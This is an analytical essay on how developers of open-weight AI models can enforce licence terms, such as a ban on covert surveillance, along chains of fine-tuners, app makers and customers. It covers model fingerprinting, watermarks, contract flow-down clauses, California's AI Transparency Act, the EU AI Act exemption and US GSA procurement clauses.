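A developer examining a model on someone else's server has to rely on its answers. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) is based on the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. When asked repeatedly for a random number between 1 and 100, a model gives a few numbers more often than others, and these numbers differ between models. Bruckner put ten such questions to 165 models in four languages, usually 30 times each, at a total cost of about $34.

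He then scored the distance between two models' answers from 0, for identical patterns, to 1, for patterns with nothing in common. For example, if one model always answers "heads" when asked to flip a coin and another answers "heads" half the time, the distance between them on that question is about 0.31. The overall distance between two models is the average over all 40 combinations of question and language.

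Bruckner identified each model's family by finding its closest neighbour, and was correct 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent by chance. A second test checked whether a server was running exactly the model claimed. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the test wrongly rejected 7.3 percent of matches and wrongly accepted 7.3 percent of non-matches. The error rate rose to 10.6 percent when the test used only about 120 short questions.

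These error rates are too high for a search of the whole market. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 apps, of which 20 use its model. The test would correctly flag about 19 of the 20, but would also wrongly flag about 72 of the other 980, so roughly four out of five flagged apps would not use the model. The test is more useful when someone has already complained about a particular app.

It would also probably work less well on a modified model. Bruckner's second test compares samples from the same model, whereas the app maker uses a fine-tuned version whose most common answers may have changed. The 59.5 percent success rate in identifying families is a better guide to that task. The provider may matter too. In 10 of 34 comparisons, supposedly the same model gave such different answers on two providers' servers that it looked like two different models. Some providers may have substituted or compressed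 the model, or the fingerprint may depend partly on how they run it.

Bruckner also could not distinguish the answers of one company's flagship model from those of an open-weight Qwen model. That is a good reason to ask the company questions, but many Qwen models have licences that let companies build on them and sell the result under their own name.

Bruckner's method may not work at all in the surveillance example, because it needs a model that answers written questions and a video-analysis app may return only alerts and marked-up footage. The developer would then need a different test, or a court order to inspect the server.

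### Watermarks in what a model produces

A watermark lets a developer recognise a model's output without access to the model. In one common method for text, the software uses a secret key to divide the possible words into two equal groups before choosing each word, and slightly favours one group. Ordinary writing would use the favoured group about half the time, or for about 100 words in a 200-word passage. If 140 of the words come from that group, the probability of getting so many by chance is less than one in ten million.

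McDuff and colleagues suggest that watermarks and fingerprints could help track licence violations. A watermark suits restrictions on what people publish, such as a ban on disinformation, because the forbidden text is itself the evidence. But everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same file, so the watermark would identify only the model, not the person who used it.

Open weights also make a watermark easy to avoid. If the software that runs the model adds the mark, the recipient can use different software. A developer could instead train the model to produce the mark, but *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* warns that watermarks may not survive further training, which is what the fine-tuning firm does. A provider that keeps its model on its own servers does not have this problem because it controls the software.

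Even a watermark that nobody could remove would not reveal the security company's use of the model, because the company gives its reports on the employees only to its client. The developer has nothing to test unless someone who has seen a report hands over a copy.

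## Drafting a model licence for a chain of recipients

The security company in the surveillance example may never see the developer's licence, and no scanner will detect that the company is following its client's employees. The drafter of the surveillance ban can still decide who owes a duty to whom at each transfer, and has three designs to choose from: a direct licence from the developer to every recipient, a clause that each firm copies into its next contract, and a statutory duty.

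In each version of the example below, the fine-tuning firm clicks "I agree" on the developer's page and publishes its fine-tuned model. The app maker downloads that model and runs it on a private server. The security company pays for the app but never receives the weights.

### A direct licence

The developer can write, as in the GPL, that everyone who receives the model or a modified version automatically gets a licence from the developer. The fine-tuning firm clicked to accept the licence, so it has promised to obey the surveillance ban and to pass on the terms. If it breaks either promise, the developer could sue it for breach of contract, although copyright law might override the promise to pass on the terms. The firm publishes its model, so the developer could also see for itself if the licence is missing.

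The app maker has not agreed to any terms, so it has no obligations to the developer unless copyright protects the weights, which is doubtful. If it does, the app maker must meet the conditions on copying and distribution, but probably not the surveillance ban. Only the developer could sue, and it would first have to discover that its model was running on someone else's server.

The security company copies nothing, so the direct licence does not bind it. The app maker is the firm most likely to notice the surveillance, because it processes the footage. The employees may realise that someone is following them. Privacy law may let them sue, but the licence does not.

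### A clause that each party copies

A clause based on the defence department's cybersecurity rule might forbid the recipient to use the model to track an identifiable person covertly. It would also require the recipient to copy the whole clause, including this requirement, into every agreement that lets someone else receive or use the model.

The fine-tuning firm makes this promise to the developer, and to keep it, the firm must get the app maker to accept the clause before downloading. The app maker is then bound to the fine-tuning firm, which could sue but has little reason to. The developer could sue the app maker only as a third-party beneficiary, so the clause should also require every agreement to name the developer as one.

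The app maker passes the clause to the security company in its terms of service. If it notices the surveillance, it can close the account, which is quicker than suing but means losing a customer. If each agreement named the developer as a beneficiary, the developer could also sue the security company, which it could not do under a direct licence.

The design fails if the fine-tuning firm posts its model without asking anyone to agree to any terms. The app maker and the security company then owe no duty under the clause, unless the app maker has agreed to the developer's terms elsewhere. The developer can sue the fine-tuning firm, but would struggle to prove that it lost money. The licence could require a fixed payment for each omission, though American courts refuse to enforce such sums if they are really penalties.

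### A statutory duty

Suppose a state law forbids anyone from using AI to track a person covertly, and forbids suppliers from knowingly serving anyone who does. The security company is bound from its first day as a customer, whatever its contract says. The fine-tuning firm and the app maker are bound once they know about the surveillance. The fine-tuning firm will probably never know, because it does not see who uses the app.

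The state attorney general could sue any of them, but would depend on complaints from the employees or from staff at the app maker. The employees could sue only if the legislature gave them that right. The developer would also need the legislature's permission to sue under the statute. The duty would survive even if the developer went out of business.

A state law also has limited reach. The United States can regulate exported chips abroad partly because foreign companies need American technology, but a state has no similar leverage over a security company in another country. McDuff and colleagues argued in 2024 that licences can fill the gap while legislators catch up with new technology. Developers can also write licence terms to suit a particular model's weaknesses. Translation errors that hardly matter in casual use could be dangerous in a medical document, and a general law is unlikely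 to set a separate rule for each model's error rate.

### How many chains might keep the licence

A simple calculation shows how quickly the licence could disappear along a chain. Suppose that 85 percent of fine-tuned models keep the licence of the model they came from, and that 64.5 percent of applications keep the licence of the model they use. Both figures come from the studies of Hugging Face and GitHub. After three generations of fine-tuning, about 61 percent of the models still have the licence. Once someone builds an application on each of them, the share falls to about 40 percent:

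0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.645 ≈ 0.40

The surveillance example has only one generation of fine-tuning, so the equivalent figure is 55 percent. This figure excludes the last transfer, from the app maker to the security company, because the studies did not cover what providers of hosted services tell their customers.

The calculation assumes that every generation has the same rate of loss and that publishers in a chain act independently. In practice, careful publishers probably tend to appear in the same chains, as do careless ones. If 85 percent of chains consisted entirely of careful publishers and the rest entirely of careless ones, 85 percent of chains would keep the licence through all three generations, rather than 61 percent.

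The 40 percent estimate also counts every change of licence as a loss, even a corrected label or an added restriction, which pushes the estimate down. Other problems push it up. The 85 percent figure comes mostly from permissive licences and leaves out people who hide where a model came from. If the 64.5 percent survival rate were replaced with the 4.2 percent rate for AI-specific labels, fewer than 3 percent of chains would keep the label. The 40 percent therefore illustrates how losses compound and is not a forecast for any particular licence.

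#### Losing the notice and losing the duty

Duties that rest on copyright or a statute still apply when the licence notice is missing, but leaving out a contract clause usually ends the duty for everyone further down the chain. So if the licence disappears in 60 percent of chains, that does not mean 60 percent of the final recipients are free to ignore it.

Keeping the notice does not guarantee that the app maker has a duty to follow the ban either, because they can read it without accepting it. A developer that wants to know how well its licence is working should therefore sample derived models and check whether each model's page shows the terms and whether it makes people agree to them.

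### Who has a reason to complain

Copyleft lets recipients demand source code. The owner of a home security camera who wants to repair or improve its software needs that code and will notice if the manufacturer does not supply it. The Vizio case arose because a buyer wanted the code and could prove the purchase.

None of the recipients benefits from a surveillance ban. The security company wants the information, the app maker wants the subscription, and the fine-tuning firm gains nothing from policing either of them. The employees have the strongest reason to complain, but they are outside the chain and do not know which model the app uses. In the Navy radar example, by contrast, the customer wrote the clause, pays for the work and suffers if a supplier leaks the drawings.

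The developer may care about its reputation or about the people its model could harm, but so far these concerns have not led to lawsuits. Henderson and Lemley found that developers had only suspended some accounts on their own platforms. They doubt that legal costs explain this, because several of the companies are among the largest in the world and some lawyers would probably take the worst cases for free. They attribute it instead to the developers' weak legal position. Both explanations could apply to a small laboratory, which has less money and the same doubtful copyright.

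A licence can encourage other people to report breaches. Like the False Claims Act, it could promise a reward to insiders who do so, such as an app maker's employees. It could also require each app to name its underlying model and give an address for complaints. Such reports matter most to universities and small organisations, which may struggle to monitor use themselves, as McDuff and colleagues note.

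### Which uses to forbid

Before including a prohibition, a drafter can ask what evidence would prove a breach. A ban on using the model "to harm others" leaves a court to decide what counts as harm. The court can more easily apply a ban on using the model to locate or follow an identifiable person on video without their written consent, because it can compare an app's logs with the signed consent forms.

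Some harmful uses can't be identified from the model's output alone. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a phishing email that looks identical to a harmless one. A ban on phishing is still worth having, but to enforce it the developer would need evidence of what the sender intended.

A precise ban is easier to evade. The security company could track an employee's car and argue that it was not following a person. A narrow list will also miss harms that nobody foresaw when the developer released the model. The developer could reserve the right to update the list, as Google did with the older Gemma models, but a business may hesitate to build a product on terms that can change after it has invested. A few precise bans are probably the better choice for a model that will reach many recipients, because people at the end of the chain have to understand the terms without asking the developer.

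The ban also needs exceptions. Police may have a court order to watch someone, and a researcher may need to test whether the model can follow people. Henderson and Lemley warn that restrictive terms discourage good-faith research. A sentence allowing tests on consenting volunteers would protect some of that research.

Few developers can draft all this alone. In 2024 McDuff and colleagues interviewed four AI researchers and software developers who had released projects under responsible AI licences (RAILs). One said that licensing was "not our expertise". Another had avoided modifying an existing open-source licence because users would find it hard to tell the versions apart. Standard clauses help with both problems, but drafters still have to choose the ones that suit their model. People who used the online RAIL generator seldom chose optional clauses about death or injury, perhaps because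 they were thinking of models that generate text. Those clauses would matter more for a model that controls a robot.

### Who should have rights under the licence

There is little reason to leave out a direct grant, which takes only a sentence or two. It protects the app maker from losing its permission because of something the fine-tuning firm did, and it gives the developer a stronger claim if a court decides that copyright protects the weights. It also helps with any code released with the model. The main danger is relying on it alone, since it may grant nothing the recipient needs and does not reach customers of a hosted service.

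Enforcement rights for people harmed by a forbidden use are more controversial. The licence could require every agreement in the chain to let a person who has been covertly tracked sue whoever broke the ban. That person would want to sue and could show a real injury, which the developer often cannot. The EU's standard data-protection clauses already give individuals similar rights.

These rights depend on each firm copying the clauses into its contracts, so one omission can end them. They may also add little where privacy law already lets the employees sue. The larger objection is that a firm choosing between two similar models will probably avoid the one that exposes it to claims from people it has no contract with. A drafter could reduce this deterrent by limiting the right to one or two serious prohibitions, capping the damages, and making each firm liable only for its own conduct.

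A cure period like the one in version 3 of the GPL suits missing notices, most of which seem to result from carelessness and are easy to fix. It also discourages anyone hoping to make money from technical mistakes, as Patrick McHardy did with the GPL. But a cure period makes less sense for covert surveillance, because the security company cannot undo a month of following someone. The licence could allow 30 days to restore a missing notice and let the developer suspend permission immediately for a deliberate forbidden use.

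### How much control to keep over the copies

A gated download page makes each visitor accept the terms before receiving the weights. This gives the developer its best evidence of a contract, along with a name and address if it asks for them. But gating puts off people who only want to try the model, since they can often download a permissively licensed one immediately. It also covers only copies from that page, and anyone who accepts the terms can post the weights elsewhere. A developer that approves each applicant, rather than admitting everyone who accepts the terms, also weakens its claim that it has published the weights and so taken them outside American export controls.

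The fine-tuning firm's page needs a gate too. A developer could supply a ready-made one and require derived models to use it, so publishers would have fewer chances to make mistakes. Hosting sites could also copy the terms and the gate automatically whenever a publisher fills in the base-model field, though this would miss models whose publishers leave it blank.

#### Removal by a hosting platform

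A site such as Hugging Face can take down a relabelled model within hours, and its terms of service bind the person who uploaded it. The developer does not need to win a lawsuit or identify every downloader. However, copyright takedown notices apply only to copyrighted material, and the model may not qualify. The developer would then have to persuade the site that the upload breaks the site's rules.

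Removing the page does not affect the copy on the app maker's server, and the uploader can move to another site. A site that acts on weak evidence may also take down a model with no connection to the developer. The fingerprinting tests described earlier make enough mistakes for this to be a real risk. It would be safer to ask the uploader to restore the licence first and remove the page only if they refuse.

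#### Keeping the weights

A developer that offers its model only through its own servers avoids many of these problems. Each customer accepts the terms directly, and the developer can look for suspicious requests and close accounts. The developer can also correct the model or change what it refuses for everyone at once.

In the surveillance example, though, the developer's customer would be the app maker. The developer would see video arriving from the app maker's account, perhaps without knowing which client sent it or whether the people in it had consented. The developer would still need the app maker to pass on the ban, but could threaten to cut off the service if the app maker did not.

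Keeping the weights and offering the model only as a hosted service mainly burdens legitimate users. A hospital might not want to send patients' videos to another company, and researchers could not examine or freely modify the weights. The developer must also pay for the servers, and it still lacks complete control because competitors can train their own models on the answers.

McDuff and colleagues mention that a developer could also make an open-weight model deliberately bad at certain tasks. It might, for example, train the model to lose track of a person who moves from one camera to another. Every recipient would then get the limit with the weights, without having to read a licence. But the fine-tuning firm might train the ability back in, and Henderson and Lemley note that when they wrote, there was no reliable way to prevent harmful modification of released weights. The limit would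 also hinder lawful uses, such as finding a lost child in an airport.

For a model whose worst uses are serious but uncommon, the most complete private arrangement would be a gated release with a licence granted directly from the developer to each recipient, a short clause that recipients must copy into their own terms, and a period for correcting missing notices. None of these terms would stop a determined recipient, so the case for withholding the weights is much stronger if a single forbidden use could do severe and irreversible harm.

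### California's rule on licensees

Legislators can give licence terms some of the force they lack. Henderson and Lemley describe an option that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration raised in 2024, under which officials could review and approve a model's licence before its developer releases the weights. California's AI Transparency Act is narrower. It deals with the marking of AI-generated images, video and audio, not with surveillance, but it shows how a statute and a licence can work together.

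The Act's original rules required licences to include a term preserving hidden marks, and required licensors to revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering a breach. The legislature postponed these rules from January to 2 August 2026, and they were in effect for 59 days.

On 30 September, SB 1000 replaced revocation with notice and repair, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A developer must now tell licensees about their duties when it licenses a system. If the developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it breaks the Act, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send a notice. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and supplying it, including any copies or modified versions, and must report what it has done. If the licensee sends no report, or reports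 that it did neither, the developer must report the licensee to the state attorney general.

Suppose a developer learns at nine on a Monday morning that a licensee has removed the marks from its image generator. The developer could wait until nine on Thursday to send the notice, and the licensee would then have until nine the following Monday. The process can take a week, compared with four days for revocation under the old rule, but it gives an honest licensee a chance to repair its system and brings in a public authority if the licensee refuses.

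The developer has no duty to monitor licensees. This protection and the limit to "identifiable" licensees were already in the June version of the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1000* (2026). TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that the bill left model developers to police everyone downstream, and asked for direct duties on licensees. The final process gives licensees more of the work, but only after the developer has sent a notice.

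These limits give an open-weight developer an awkward incentive not to learn who uses its model or how. If it allows anonymous downloads and doesn't monitor use, it will rarely know that an identifiable licensee has broken the rules. A gated page that records names makes the licence easier to enforce, but also makes it more likely that the developer will have to act.

SB 1000 partly makes up for this by covering more companies directly. The Act used to apply only to producers of systems with more than a million monthly users or visitors. It now covers anyone who produces a generative system publicly accessible in California. A firm that publishes a fine-tuned image generator might therefore have its own duty to mark images, even if it never saw the original licence.

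From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), as amended in 2025, bars sites that offer model weights or source code for download from knowingly supplying a generative system that fails to add the marks. Developers can therefore request the removal of such a system without relying on copyright or the licence. The penalty is $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a new violation for developers and large online platforms, but that sentence of the Act does not mention hosting sites.

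Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that private individuals cannot sue under the Act, so a person deceived by an unmarked fake video must persuade the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel to act.

### Europe's open-source exemption

A use ban can leave the developer with more paperwork under the EU's AI Act. The Act excuses providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork, including technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, the licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights. The exemption does not apply to the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

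The European Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret the open-source exemption narrowly. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or noncommercial use, or if it imposes extra terms on companies with very large numbers of users, as Llama's does. A long list of forbidden uses would probably also disqualify a licence. A developer that includes only a single ban, aimed at a serious threat to people's rights, has a stronger case, but if it needs certainty it should still prepare the documents that the exemption would waive. Preparing them is a modest expense for a large company, but a small laboratory might drop the ban to avoid it.

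McDuff and colleagues point out that PEReN, a French government centre that advises digital regulators, favours very open models but wants their licences to forbid unethical uses. A developer that follows this advice may lose the EU exemption.

### Selling to the US government

A government can also use its purchasing power to demand exemption from use restrictions. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for many American agencies, proposed a clause for contracts that include AI. The draft would have given agencies an irrevocable licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract, regardless of the supplier's commercial licence (Venable, *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, 2026). Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements*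 (2026) adds that the draft would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

Suppose a federal agency with a court order had subscribed to the video-analysis app under that draft. The app maker would have promised the agency any lawful use, including covert surveillance, but would also have promised the fine-tuning firm to forbid covert surveillance. A contract between the agency and the app maker cannot cancel the developer's rights, so the app maker would have had to break one of its promises. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a similar problem for a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have been responsible for an AI provider whose standard terms it could not negotiate.

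Industry criticised the licence as too broad, as Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) recount in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA narrowed the licence in a second draft in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That draft also required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix a breach before ending a contract over it.

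GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, ahead of a formal rule. It covers purchases of large language models and products built on them. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service or click-through agreement. Wiley does not list a licence to use the model for any lawful purpose among the clause's terms. If the clause contains no such licence, a surveillance ban in a model licence conflicts with it only where the ban obstructs something else the clause requires.

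The clause is itself a flow-down clause, which contractors must pass to subcontractors that develop, deploy or run a language model handling government data. Contractors must also tell the government about a serious breach within 72 hours. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes an Nvidia executive's comment on the June draft: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA took much the same approach. A developer that only posts weights online and never handles an agency's data is probably not a subcontractor under the clause. An app maker that sells a language-model product to an agency must comply, and should check the licences of the models it uses before it signs.
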